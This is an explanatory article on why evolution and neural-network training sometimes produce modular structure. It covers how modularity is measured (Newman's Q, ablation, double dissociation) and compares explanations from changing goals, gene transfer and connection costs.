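# When learning and evolution produce modular structure

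## What modularity is and how it is measured

Modularity is the degree to which a system divides into parts that interact strongly within themselves and weakly with one another. Living things are modular at many scales. The heart and the liver are separate organs connected by a few vessels. Many proteins consist of nearly independent sections, which evolution has moved from one protein to another, and food webs divide into compartments. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (Lorenz, Jeng and Deem, 2012) surveys examples from all of these levels. The brain is modular too. In almost every healthy person, particular regions of the cortex respond mainly to faces, to speech or to the thoughts of other people.

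Engineers build in modules on purpose, and Herbert Simon illustrated why with a parable in 1962. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of a thousand parts each. Tempus assembles each watch in one go, so an unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down to answer the telephone. Hora first makes stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so he loses little work at each interruption, and he prospers. A species with a modular body has a similar advantage, since a mutation can alter one part without upsetting the rest. But this helps mostly in the long run, when conditions change, and selection acts on the animals alive now. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, therefore doubt that selection for adaptability is strong enough to explain all the modularity in nature.

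In a simple simulation of evolution, a program creates a population of random networks, scores each one on a task, copies the high scorers more often than the low ones, and makes small random changes (mutations) in the copies. It repeats this for thousands of generations. This method finds good solutions, but they rarely resemble an engineer's design. According to Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, the evolved systems can almost never be divided into subsystems. Even a population that starts with a modular design soon loses it, because so many possible mutations add a link between modules that one of them nearly always raises the score. Real evolution also works by mutation and selection, yet it produces modular structure, so the simple simulations must lack something that living populations have.

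The same question arises for artificial neural networks, which usually get their structure through training rather than evolution. A network is made of units arranged in layers, and each unit holds a number. To compute its number, a unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by an adjustable weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function. Training normally uses gradient descent. The training program measures the network's error on some examples (the loss), calculates which small change to each weight would reduce that error, and moves all the weights slightly in that direction. Evolution instead tries random changes and keeps the ones that help. In their basic forms, both procedures score only the network's answers and don't reward modular structure.

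Most language models are transformers, a type of network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. In a dense transformer, every token passes through all the weights. In a mixture of experts, a component called a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. Designers divide a mixture of experts by hand, but training determines what each expert does. Any division in a dense transformer has to come from training.

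### Why modular solutions are rare

Clune and colleagues evolved small networks on a task that splits in two. Each network receives eight inputs, which represent the left four and right four pixels of a tiny retina. Certain patterns on either half count as objects, and the network must detect whether both halves contain one. A person would build a detector for each half and a final step that combines their outputs. When networks were selected only for correct answers, the median network classified 98 percent of the 256 possible patterns correctly after 25,000 generations, but the left and right inputs did not end up in separate modules in any of the 50 runs.

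To find out why, Clune and colleagues searched directly for the best network at each combination of modularity and wiring cost. They found networks that performed perfectly across the whole range, from tangled networks to those divided into separate modules. Selection for correct answers alone therefore doesn't push a population away from tangled networks, provided that evolution can find good ones among them.

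An example by Kashtan and colleagues is small enough to check by hand. Take a system with two inputs, v₁ and v₂, and two outputs:

u₁ = a₁₁v₁ + a₁₂v₂

u₂ = a₂₁v₁ + a₂₂v₂

The task is to turn the input (1, 1) into the output (1, 1). The first output is correct whenever a₁₁ + a₁₂ = 1, which gives a line of solutions that includes (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (3, −2). In the modular solution each output depends only on its own input, so a₁₁ = 1 and a₁₂ = 0, which is a single point on the line. The same is true of the second output. A search that stops as soon as it reaches the line has practically no chance of stopping at the modular point.

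Kashtan and colleagues then add a small cost proportional to the sum of the squares of the four weights, which makes matters worse for modularity. The modular solution has two weights of 1, so its sum of squares is 2. If all four weights are ½, the sum is only 1, so the fittest system is the one in which everything connects to everything.

The example is deliberately underdetermined, since one input-output pair cannot determine four numbers. Large neural networks are often in a similar position, with many more weights than their task needs. Lorenz and colleagues argue more generally that modular designs are an exponentially small fraction of possible designs, and that the best design is often not modular. Clune and colleagues add that modular designs are at a disadvantage only when comparing the best of each kind. A search that would never have found the best non-modular design can still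 do better among the modular ones.

### Structure, function and the score Q

A network is structurally modular if its units form groups with dense connections within them and few between them. It is functionally modular if different parts serve different tasks, so that damage can disrupt one task and spare another. The two kinds of modularity often occur together, but neither guarantees the other.

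Both also differ from the specialisation of single units. A unit that responds strongly to faces and weakly to houses is selective, and neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have long treated selectivity as a sign of modules. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, argue that selectivity is only a proxy for modularity. A selective unit may contribute nothing to the network's answers about faces, and a network with no selective units may still process its tasks separately.

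For structure there is a standard score, Q, which Newman and Girvan, in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, introduced in 2004. It applies to a particular way of dividing a network into groups. In the notation of Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, it reads

Q = Σₛ [ lₛ/L − (dₛ/2L)² ]

where the sum runs over the groups, L is the number of links in the whole network, lₛ is the number of links inside group s, and dₛ is the total number of link ends attached to the nodes of that group. The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the group. The second is the share to expect by chance. A network with L links has 2L link ends. If the links joined nodes at random, each end would land in group s with probability dₛ/2L, and both ends would do so with roughly the square of that.

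Two triangles joined by a single link make a convenient example. There are 7 links, 3 inside each triangle and 1 between them. Two corners of each triangle have 2 links and the third has 3, so each triangle has 7 of the 14 link ends. Hence

Q = 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²) = 2 × (0.429 − 0.25) ≈ 0.36

Other divisions of the same network score lower. With all six nodes in one group, every link falls inside it, but so does every link expected by chance, so Q is 0. Splitting off a single corner that has 2 links gives about −0.04. Newman explains in *Modularity and community structure in networks* that a good division must have fewer links between groups than chance would produce. The subtraction is necessary because a search for the division with the fewest links between groups would put every node into one group.

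To score a network as a whole, researchers look for the division with the highest Q. The number of possible divisions grows so fast with network size that they use approximate searches. Newman and Girvan give 0.3 to 0.7 as the usual range for networks with strong groups, but the maximum Q depends on the number of groups, and for two equal groups it is 0.5. Random networks can also reach high values by chance, so Fortunato and Barthélemy insist on comparing Q with its values in random networks of the same size.

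Choosing the division with the highest modularity score, Q, can miss small modules in a large network. In a ring of 30 clusters, each with five fully connected nodes and a single link to each neighbouring cluster, the obvious division into 30 groups has a Q of 0.876. Merging neighbouring clusters into 15 pairs raises Q to 0.888, even though that division is wrong.

Neural networks add a difficulty, because Q is defined for graphs and a network must first be converted into one. In a small evolved network, a link is either present or absent. After ordinary training, nearly every unit in one layer has a non-zero weight to every unit in the next, so counting links doesn't reveal modules. A researcher can use the sizes of the weights as link strengths, drop weights below some threshold, or link units whose activity rises and falls together. These methods produce different graphs, and none is clearly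 right. The size of a weight is also a poor guide to how much information passes along it. A large weight from a unit whose activity never changes carries none, and the effects of two large weights can cancel out.

An experiment by Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, shows how far a network's wiring can differ from the way its parts divide the work. They built a network from two densely connected halves of 100 units each and controlled p, the fraction of possible links between the halves that existed. For this design Q = ½ × (1 − p)/(1 + p). Each half received a different handwritten digit, and the network had to report one digit or the other, depending on whether the two were both odd or both even. The task requires each half to send the other only one bit, indicating whether its own digit is odd or even. The halves could therefore have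 specialised, each on its own digit.

For the most part, the halves did not specialise. Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They retrained a narrow output channel of each half to identify one of the two digits, looked for the small set of weights that sufficed for each digit, and checked how much a half's activity changed when only the other half's digit changed. By the first and third measures, specialisation began to rise only above a Q of 0.49, when fewer than 1 in 100 of the possible cross-links remained. The second measure rose earlier, but only slightly until Q reached about 0.4. At a Q of 0.35, almost the score of the two triangles, there was little or no specialisation. These results come from one small design with one task, and the exact thresholds may not carry over to other networks, but they are enough to show that functional modules can't be inferred from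 a wiring diagram alone.

### Ablation and double dissociation

The direct way to find out what a part does is to disable it. Researchers do this in a neural network through ablation, which means switching off or replacing the activity of chosen units and seeing what the network can no longer do. Neurologists have reasoned the same way from strokes and injuries for over a century, though they could not choose where the damage occurred.

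The simplest form of ablation sets the chosen units to zero. But those units may never be zero in normal operation, so the network may fail merely because later layers receive unfamiliar input. A gentler method replaces each unit's activity with its value on a slightly different problem. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, do this with pairs of inputs such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The replacement values come from ordinary arithmetic, so the intervention mostly removes the units' information about the particular sum. They obtained similar results with zeros and with average values, which suggests that the choice of replacement value mattered little in their case.

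A single ablation can be misleading evidence of modularity. If damaging part A of a model ruins its arithmetic but leaves its grammar intact, part A may be an arithmetic module, or arithmetic may just be the more fragile skill and fail first wherever the model is damaged. Finding a part B whose loss ruins grammar but leaves arithmetic intact rules out the second explanation, because fragility can't explain both results. This pair of results is called a double dissociation, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends it as the stronger evidence for both brains and artificial networks. Most damage harms every skill to some degree, so a fair score has to weigh the intended loss against the collateral loss.

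The test doesn't specify what counts as a part. A part could be a set of units, but information in a network need not be divided up by unit. For example, a layer might have two units, x and y, with task A depending on the sum x + y and task B on the difference x − y. Switching off either unit damages both tasks. The tasks are still perfectly separable, because holding the sum fixed while the difference varies disables A and leaves B untouched. The sum and the difference are directions in the layer's activity. A set of such directions spans a subspace, and here each task has its own subspace, which is not aligned with either unit.

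Saha and colleagues tested for such modules using a strict version of their test for sets of units and two looser versions for subspaces. Some of the networks they tested were small recurrent networks (which feed their own activity back in at each time step) trained on eleven cognitive tasks. One type of these networks was thought to lack modules. In that type, removing sets of units produced no double dissociation between a pair of unrelated tasks, but removing subspaces produced a clear one.

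This finding is different from superposition, in which many features share a limited number of a neural network's dimensions. Superposition concerns how a network stores features, and it leaves open whether disrupting one computation would spare another. The looser definition also makes overfitting easier, because a search with enough freedom to rotate the axes can find a division that fits the data it was tuned on. Results about subspaces are therefore trustworthy only when the ablation also works on new data. Saha and colleagues ran theirs on held-out data.

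### What drives a unit and what it affects

Ablation measures a part's effect on the output. Much other work groups units by the inputs that activate them. In a network that reads handwritten digits, two units might both respond to a closed loop, while one raises the score for "8" and the other lowers the score for "1". Grouping units by input would put these two together, but grouping them by effect might not.

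Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, tested whether this matters in practice. They trained 270 small networks on handwritten digits, varying the penalties on the weights, and kept the 249 that reached at least 80 percent accuracy. They then computed the similarity between every pair of units in a layer, treated it as the strength of a link, and searched for the grouping of units with the highest Q.

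They used four basic measures of similarity, each in a raw and a rescaled version, for eight in total. Two are "upstream" measures, based on how the activity of two units varies together across images and how sensitive both units are to the same pixels. The other two are "downstream" measures. One compares the two units' effects on the output layer, and the other is whether one unit's effect on the error depends on the other's activity.

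Lange and colleagues found that measures within each family usually agreed but that, contrary to their expectation, an upstream and a downstream measure put the units of the same layer into largely different groups. The mismatch was also present in untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly. Digit recognition may not divide naturally into subtasks, so the two kinds of grouping might match better on a task that does. Until someone shows that they do, a group of units with similar responses is only a candidate module, and confirming it requires ablation.

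Redundancy among units can also raise Q without dividing the work any further. Dropout, a training method that switches off random units at each step, raised Q more than any penalty on the weights, the opposite of what Lange and colleagues had predicted. It made units within a group behave like near-copies of one another, presumably because a copy can stand in for a missing unit, but it hardly changed the number of groups.

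### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed four kinds of explanation for why some networks become modular when modular solutions are so rare. The first is changing goals. In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, Kashtan and Alon propose that if successive goals combine the same sub-problems in different ways, networks with a module for each sub-problem adapt fastest. Second, Clune and colleagues propose that the cost of connections favours sparsely wired networks, which tend to be modular. Third, modules may be by-products of how networks grow and mutate. Lorenz and colleagues review gene duplication as one possible source, and *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, 2013) examines the mathematical form of mutations as another. The fourth explanation is interference between tasks. When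 two tasks share weights, a change that improves one can worsen the other, and keeping the tasks apart removes this conflict.

Whether people can understand a trained network part by part depends partly on which of these forces acts on it, because a researcher can study or repair a module on its own only if the rest of the network does not rely on the module's inner details.

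## The case for changing goals that share sub-problems

An organism's surroundings change, but many of the problems it faces stay the same. Every animal has to eat, avoid being eaten and reproduce, and a new habitat changes only the details of these tasks and how they combine. Nadav Kashtan gives this example in *Switching Goals*, the Weizmann Institute's summary of the research for general readers. He and Uri Alon based an explanation of modularity on this pattern. They study modularly varying goals (MVG), a sequence of goals that share sub-problems but combine them differently.

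If a network has a separate part for each sub-problem, a few new links between the parts may be enough to meet a new goal that shares those sub-problems. In a network without separate parts, the links that would have to change also help to solve the sub-problems, so changing them to suit the new goal usually disrupts those solutions. Kashtan and Alon argue that when goals keep changing in this way, networks that adapt quickly outcompete networks that are slightly better at any single goal.

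### Logic circuits and a small retina

Kashtan and Alon tested the idea in simulations that they published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2005. In one experiment they evolved circuits of NAND gates. A NAND gate outputs 0 if both of its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise, and a circuit with enough of them can compute any logical function. Each circuit had four inputs, x, y, w and z, and a string of bits (its genome) specified the wiring. The goal was

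(x XOR y) AND (w XOR z)

where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. In other runs the program replaced the AND with an OR after 20 generations, changed it back after another 20, and so on.

A circuit's fitness is the share of the 16 possible inputs for which it gives the right output. The two goals require different outputs when exactly one of the XORs is true, which happens for 8 of the 16 inputs. A circuit that is perfect for one goal therefore has a fitness of only one half just after a switch to the other.

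With a constant goal, evolution typically produced compact circuits without clear parts. Kashtan and colleagues show one with 10 gates. Their example from the runs with switching goals has 11 gates in three modules. Two modules compute the XORs, and the third combines their outputs. Changing a few connections switches the third module between AND and OR.

The extra gate puts the modular design at a disadvantage as soon as the goal stops changing. *Facilitated Variation* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2008) reports that circuits that evolved under switching goals lost much of their adaptability within a few tens of generations under a constant goal, provided that selection slightly favoured small circuits.

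The other experiment evolved small neural networks on the eight-pixel retina task that Clune and colleagues later adopted. When the goal was always to detect an object on both sides, the evolved networks were not modular. Kashtan and Alon then alternated the goal between "left and right" and "left or right". The networks now developed one module for each side and a small final part that combined the two answers, and only the final part had to change when the goal switched.

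Kashtan and Alon explain both results in terms of the space of all possible networks. Repeatedly switching goals seems to move the population into a part of that space where good solutions to each goal lie close together, and the networks there seem to be modular.

### Why a moving target is easier to hit

Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007) found in *Varying environments can speed up evolution* that changing goals can speed up evolution, even though the population keeps losing what it has just gained. They counted the generations a random starting population needed to solve a goal perfectly, with the goal either held constant or changed from time to time. Changing between goals that shared sub-problems gave the largest speed-up, and the speed-up was larger for harder goals.

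The speed-up is the time needed under a constant goal divided by the time needed under switching goals. In the logic circuits, it grew roughly as the constant-goal time raised to the power 0.7 ± 0.1. At an exponent of 0.7, a goal that takes ten times as long as another under constant conditions takes only about twice as long under switching. Alternating between randomly chosen goals rarely produced a speed-up and usually left the population with no good solution to either goal.

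The simulations suggest that switching goals helps because a population with a constant goal gets stuck at a design that no small change improves, although much better designs exist further away. A new goal changes which mutations are useful, so the population starts evolving again.

Parter and colleagues found that after a few thousand generations of switching between goals, a circuit could often adapt to a familiar goal within a single generation, usually through one or two mutations. Circuits that had evolved under a constant goal needed about a dozen times as many generations and about five times as many mutations to adapt to a changed goal. In the circuits that had evolved under switching goals, a typical mutation in one module changed the output of gates in the other modules by 1 percent, compared with 4 percent in the constant-goal circuits.

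### The two-by-two model

Simulations show that switching works in particular cases, but it is hard to tell why from simulations alone. Kashtan and colleagues therefore analysed the small system described earlier, in which the weights a₁₁ and a₁₂ combine two inputs into the first output, and a₂₁ and a₂₂ combine the same inputs into the second.

Fitness falls with the squared error of each output and with ε times the sum of the four squared weights. ε is small because correct outputs matter more than small weights. The two outputs use different weights, so we can analyze the first output's weights separately.

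With the single goal (1, 1) → (1, 1), these two weights contribute

F₁ = −ε(a₁₁² + a₁₂²) − (a₁₁ + a₁₂ − 1)²

Setting both derivatives to zero gives a₁₁ = a₁₂ = 1/(2 + ε), which is practically the ½ of the tangled solution described earlier.

Now add the goal (1, −1) → (1, −1). On its own it also has a tangled solution, with weights of ½ and −½. But a system that meets both goals has to satisfy two equations for each output:

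a₁₁ + a₁₂ = 1 and a₁₁ − a₁₂ = 1

a₂₁ + a₂₂ = 1 and a₂₁ − a₂₂ = −1

The first pair gives a₁₁ = 1 and a₁₂ = 0, and the second gives a₂₁ = 0 and a₂₂ = 1. Together these form the identity matrix, in which each output copies its own input. This modular solution is the point where the two goals' lines of solutions cross.

The model also explains the speed. Kashtan and colleagues assume that evolution climbs the fitness slope, so that each weight changes at a rate proportional to the fitness gained by changing it. It helps to follow the sum s = a₁₁ + a₁₂ and the difference d = a₁₁ − a₁₂ instead of the weights themselves. Under the first goal they obey

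ds/dt = −2(2 + ε)s + 4

dd/dt = −2εd

The rates 2(2 + ε) and 2ε are the system's eigenvalues, and they determine how fast it settles in each direction. For ε = 0.01 they are 4.02 and 0.02, so the sum approaches its target within about a quarter of a time unit, while the difference needs about 50 units. The system therefore reaches the line of correct solutions quickly, then moves slowly along it towards the solution with the lowest cost. This movement is slow because the outputs stay correct along the line, so only the small saving in cost drives any change.

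Under the second goal, selection instead pulls the difference quickly towards 1, while the sum drifts slowly towards 0. If the goals alternate well before the slow drift has much effect, selection strongly corrects both quantities in turn, and the system soon reaches the crossing point.

The case of very fast switching is the easiest to calculate. The weights hardly move between two switches, so the small steps taken under the two goals add up. The result is the same as climbing the average of the two fitness functions, much as one training batch with examples of two tasks averages their errors. With half of the time spent on each goal, the equations become

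ds/dt = −2(1 + ε)s + 2

dd/dt = −2(1 + ε)d + 2

Both quantities settle at 1/(1 + ε), so a₁₁ is almost exactly 1 and a₁₂ is exactly 0. For ε = 0.01 both rates are 2.02, so there is no longer a slow direction, and the system settles in about half a time unit instead of 50. The goals don't need equal shares of the time, as long as both shares are much larger than ε.

A smaller ε makes a constant goal slower to solve but hardly changes the time needed when goals switch. The speed-up from switching therefore grows in proportion to the difficulty of the constant goal, whereas in the logic circuits it grows more slowly, as the difficulty to the power of 0.7.

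Kashtan and colleagues prove corresponding results for systems with N inputs and N outputs. If a goal consists of k < N input-output pairs, each output has N − k slow directions. Alternating between several modular goals removes all of these slow directions if the goals together contain at least N independent pairs. In an example with three inputs, the modular solution has a penalty of 5ε, while the best solution to one of the goals alone has a penalty of 3.7ε. Once the goals stop changing, the system returns to the lower-penalty, non-modular solution in a time of about 1/ε.

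### What the model assumes

In a linear system, one set of weights can meet both goals, so showing it both goals together would work just as well as alternating between them. Kashtan and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation. A logic circuit with one output can't compute both the AND goal and the OR goal, so it has to change whenever the goal switches. To approximate this in the linear system, they also alternated between goals whose modular solutions differed by 0.1 in one weight. The system still became modular, then moved back and forth between the two solutions.

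The model also shows that the modules come from the goals. If the second goal were (1, −1) → (0, 0) instead, the only system that met both goals would have all four weights at ½. Alternating between the goals would lead to this non-modular solution just as quickly. Changing goals speeds up the search for whatever solution the goals share, but that solution is modular only if the goals divide into the same sub-problems.

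Lorenz and colleagues call this "templated modularity". Kashtan and colleagues agree in substance, since they regard modular structure as an internal representation of the world's modularity. Their explanation therefore also assumes that natural environments change by recombining the same sub-problems.

Some biologists doubt that natural selection alternates between such neatly related goals. Bacteria from changeable habitats tend to have more modular metabolic networks, which is some evidence that it does. But not every trait faces changing demands. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* points out that modularly varying goals require demands that keep fluctuating, and that its own mechanism may apply better to many features of plant and animal bodies. An organism that repeatedly meets the same few conditions can also evolve a sensor, for the season for example, and change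 its behaviour without new mutations instead of being rewired each time. The simulated circuits could not do this because they had no input indicating which goal was in force.

### Goals that differ from place to place

Conditions also vary between places, and a species often lives in several at once. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* (Kashtan, Parter and colleagues, 2009) describes a simulation of four neighbouring populations of logic circuits. Each place had its own goal that combined the same sub-problems differently, and a tenth of each population migrated every generation.

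These differences alone did not produce modules. Each population evolved a compact circuit for its own goal, with an average modularity of 0.16. This score is a rescaled version of Q that is near 0 for tangled networks and usually above 0.3 for modular ones. Kashtan and colleagues then wiped out one randomly chosen population every 100 generations and let migrants from the neighbouring places compete for the empty space. Modularity rose to 0.40, even though the modular circuits were on average one gate larger. Extinctions did not raise modularity when all four places had the same goal.

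The newcomers adapted mostly through recombination, in which two circuits exchange parts of their genomes. One migrant might bring a working module for the inputs x and y, and another a module for w and z, and some of their offspring would have both. To trace lines of descent, Kashtan and colleagues also ran the simulation without recombination. The ancestors of a surviving circuit had moved to a new place about once every 260 generations with extinctions, and less than once every 10,000 generations without them. With extinctions, the surviving lines were therefore exposed to a series of different goals, even though the goal in each place stayed the same.

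### Random change with gene transfer

Michael Deem's group proposes a version of the explanation in which successive environments need not share any sub-problems. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Modularity in a Model of Evolving Individuals* (He, Sun and Deem, 2009), each individual is a sequence of 120 positions, which could represent the amino acids of a protein. Some pairs of positions interact, and the list of these pairs is the individual's structure. Each interacting pair adds a random number to the individual's fitness, and that number depends on what the sequence contains at the two positions. When the environment changes, each of these numbers is redrawn with a fixed probability, such as 40 percent. This procedure does not favour any particular grouping of positions.

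Selection operates at two levels in the model. Within each structure, 1,000 sequences mutate and swap blocks of ten positions, and the better half reproduces. The environment changes every 20 rounds. After 10,000 environments, 300 structures compete on the average fitness of their sequences. The best 5 percent supply the next generation of structures, with a few interactions moved at random. The number of interactions stays the same, so modularity can increase only if interactions move into the blocks.

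At the start, 22 of the 346 movable interactions were within a block, about as many as expected by chance. The number rose steadily when the environment changed and the sequences swapped blocks, but stayed at 22 if either condition was missing. A block that works well in one sequence is likely to work in another only if its fitness depends mainly on positions inside the block. Structures with this property benefit more from swapping, and the benefit matters most when the sequences have to adapt repeatedly.

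Modularity grew faster when changes in the environment were larger or more frequent. But when the environment changed more than once every five rounds, the sequences could no longer adapt in time, and modularity declined.

The swapped blocks do supply a kind of template, because their boundaries are fixed and the modularity score counts interactions within those same boundaries. In runs by He and colleagues, modularity still grew when the swapped segments began at random positions and varied in length, which partly answers this objection. Their results also depend on a rugged fitness landscape, one with many separate peaks, as Lorenz and colleagues stress in setting out the theory.

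A more serious difficulty is how structures compete in the model. Each structure is scored on its average performance over 10,000 environments, so the model rewards adaptability directly and over a very long time. Clune and colleagues doubt that this kind of selection is strong in nature.

### Repeating the retina experiment

In 2022 a small team of AI safety researchers tried to repeat the retina experiment and mostly failed. As expected, their networks were not modular under the constant goal, but they were no more modular when the goal alternated between "left and right" and "left or right". The team tried a range of mutation rates, population sizes and selection rules without finding the modular networks that Kashtan and Alon had reported.

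The team did not repeat the experiment exactly. They left out the logic circuits and used simpler rules for choosing which networks reproduce. Kashtan and Alon had divided their population into islands and copied the 50 best networks of each island to all the others every ten generations, according to Langdon's notes for a bibliography of evolutionary computing. The team argued that such details shouldn't matter if changing goals are as general a cause of modularity as Kashtan and Alon suggest. That is a fair point about the theory's scope, but it leaves open whether the original result was wrong or merely depends on its settings. The team were working on a closer copy of the experiment when they reported the failure.

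Their own explanation is that a network can become tuned to one particular switch between goals. Many tangled networks solve the "and" goal, and a few happen to be only a mutation or two away from a tangled solution to the "or" goal. If the same switch happens hundreds of times, selection can favour these networks, and they may adapt even faster than modular ones. On this view, modules help with changes that a population has not met before, which the experiment never tests.

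Parter and colleagues had already found that this kind of tuning is possible. Some pairs of goals share no sub-problems but happen to have solutions only a few mutations apart. Populations that alternated between such goals adapted quickly at every switch without becoming modular, and they generally did very badly on new goals.

The same work suggests that tuning is only part of the explanation when goals do share sub-problems. Parter and colleagues mixed equal numbers of circuits from switching and constant-goal runs and let them compete on goals that neither group had evolved under. When the new goal combined familiar sub-problems in a new way, descendants of the switching circuits took over in about 75 percent of the runs. When it contained one unfamiliar sub-problem, they took over in about 70 percent. On randomly chosen goals, the two groups did equally well. Circuits tuned only to the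 old switches should have had no advantage on the new goals. But these were logic circuits, and in some of the experiments they had evolved under three goals rather than two, so the result doesn't show that retina networks with a single repeated switch would avoid becoming tuned to that switch.

The two-by-two model suggests why the number of goals could matter. Two goals are enough there because together they determine every weight. In a larger system, two goals can leave many weights undetermined, and the easiest way to fill these in is usually not modular. The team proposed adding constraints by drawing each new goal from a large set with the same sub-problems and never using a goal twice, so that no network could become tuned to a particular switch between goals. They also allowed for a less interesting explanation of their failure, that their version of evolution can't find modular networks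 at all. Goals that never repeat would help distinguish these explanations, since they should produce modules only if tuning was the obstacle.

Later simulations of changing environments provide only indirect evidence on this question. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes a host-parasite model in which gene networks evolved towards alternating targets. Modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, even when only half of the target genes were involved in the contest with the parasite. The targets were not built from recombined sub-problems, so the result shows only that alternating between targets is not enough by itself to increase modularity. In *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025), neural networks evolved in worlds with one, two or four seasons, and those that evolved with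 more seasons were structurally simpler. However, simpler networks are not necessarily more modular, and the seasons were not designed to share sub-problems.

In one small test of varying goals with gradient descent, a researcher trained networks on pictures of two handwritten digits side by side. Some networks were always trained to output the sum of the digits. Others were trained to output a times the first digit plus b times the second, where a and b changed during training and both equalled 1 for the last 10 of 100 passes through the data. The sub-problems of reading each digit stayed the same, while the way the digits had to be combined changed.

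To compare the networks, the researcher replaced one digit at random, kept the other fixed, and scored how much the network's activity changed relative to its overall size. In a modular network, activity in the part that reads the unchanged digit should stay the same. The score was about 0.68 for the plain sum and 0.55 for the changing combination, over roughly four runs of each, and a few of the runs with changing goals failed to learn the task. Kashtan and Alon's theory predicts a drop in this direction. But the score would also fall if the activity gained a large constant component, and the researcher was not satisfied with it as a measure of modularity. A more direct test would be to ablate the units that respond to one digit and check whether the network can still read the other.

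## The case for costly connections

The explanation from changing goals requires an environment that keeps changing in the right way, but a second explanation works even if the goal never changes. Connections use an organism's material, energy and time, so selection favours networks with few, short connections, and such networks tend to be modular. On this view, modules are a by-product of that selection, as is the fast adaptation to new conditions that they allow. Clune and colleagues trace the idea back to an 1899 textbook by the neuroanatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal, but they were the first to test it in simulated evolution.

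The type of penalty on connections affects which solution is favoured. In the two-by-two example, a penalty on the squared weights favoured the tangled solution, in which all four weights are ½. Suppose instead that every link adds the same penalty, whatever its weight. Each output needs only one link, so the systems with the lowest total penalty have two links. The tangled system has four, so its penalty is twice as large.

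Four different systems have two links. Each output can copy its own input, the outputs can copy each other's inputs, both can copy the first input, or both can copy the second. Only the first two systems consist of separate parts. If the penalty on links also rises with link length, and each output lies next to its own input, the system in which each output copies its own input has the lowest penalty. A penalty on links therefore removes the advantage of the tangled solution, but the layout of inputs and outputs can influence which modules appear.

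### Where connections are expensive

The evidence for such costs is strongest in nervous systems. A nerve fibre takes material to grow and energy to maintain and use, and a longer fibre delays the signal more. Clune and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that the total length of wiring in nervous systems is close to the minimum possible, because long connections are rare and neurons sit where they keep connections short. Wiring also takes up space, and a brain in which every neuron connected to every other would not fit into a skull. Bullinaria, in *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems*, cites a calculation that wiring would fill about 60 percent of brain tissue in the best design, which is close to the actual share.

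The case is mostly conjecture for networks of genes and proteins. Clune and colleagues suggest that only a limited number of regulatory proteins can fit near a gene, that only a limited number of partners can fit on a protein's surface, and that extra steps in a signalling pathway may delay an urgent response. They leave these ideas for future work. In a bacterium, signalling molecules diffuse through the whole cell, so it is hard to say what an additional link would cost or how long it would be. Yet these networks are often modular too, so the cost of wiring is unlikely to explain all biological modularity.

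### The retina task with a cost on links

In the retina runs described earlier, Clune and colleagues selected networks only for correct answers. They compared those runs with 50 others in which they also selected for low connection costs. The goal in both conditions was always to detect an object on both sides, and each run lasted 25,000 generations with a population of 1,000 networks.

The cost was the sum of the squared lengths of all links. The inputs and the output had fixed positions, and the program placed the inner nodes where this sum was smallest. The cost did not depend on the weights, so a strong link added as much to it as a weak one of the same length.

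The program gave accuracy more weight than cost. To choose a parent, it compared two random networks. Three times out of four, it chose the more accurate one. In the rest, it chose a network that was at least as good as the other on both accuracy and cost and better on one of them. If neither network met that test, it chose the one whose combination of scores was less common in the population. Considering cost more often, even every time, gave similar results.

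| Result | Accuracy only | Accuracy and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with a perfect detector for each half | 0% | 39% |
| Median share of patterns classified correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

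Clune and colleagues call the left-right split functional modularity, but they measure it from the wiring, by dividing each network into the two groups that give the highest Q. A better measure of function is the share of runs in which one node's output always correctly indicated whether the left half contained an object and another node's output did the same for the right half. Neither measure involves ablation. In 44 percent of runs, the connection cost did not separate the two sides.

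To measure adaptation, Clune and colleagues collected 50 perfect networks evolved with the connection cost and 50 evolved without it. Collecting the second set took about three times as many runs. For each network, they filled a new population with copies of it, switched the goal between "left and right" and "left or right", and counted the generations until a network solved the new goal perfectly. The networks had not evolved under the new goal before the switch, so they can't have become tuned to switching in the way that the failed replication of Kashtan and Alon's experiment suggested.

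A weakness of this comparison is that networks that had evolved with the connection cost were still subject to it after the switch, while the others were not. The difference in speed therefore reflects both the networks' structure at the time of the switch and how selection worked afterwards.

### Why selection for accuracy misses the modular networks

The connection cost also improved accuracy, which is surprising because an additional demand usually makes a problem harder. Clune and colleagues offer two reasons: networks with fewer links have fewer parameters to tune, and the cost moves the population to a region of the search space with better solutions.

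The second reason comes from the search, mentioned earlier, for the best network at each combination of cost and modularity (Q). There are about 10⁹⁰ possible networks, too many to check, so the search rewarded networks for correct answers and, separately, for having a cost and a Q unlike those of any network found so far. A map drawn after 30 runs has cost on one axis and Q on the other, and shows the accuracy of the best network found at each point.

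Without a connection cost, populations settled in the region of the map where networks had high cost and low modularity. Many runs ended in parts of that region that contained no perfect networks. At the low-cost end of the map, perfect networks were more modular the lower their cost, and those with the lowest cost were highly modular. A population under pressure to reduce cost without losing accuracy moves towards this end.

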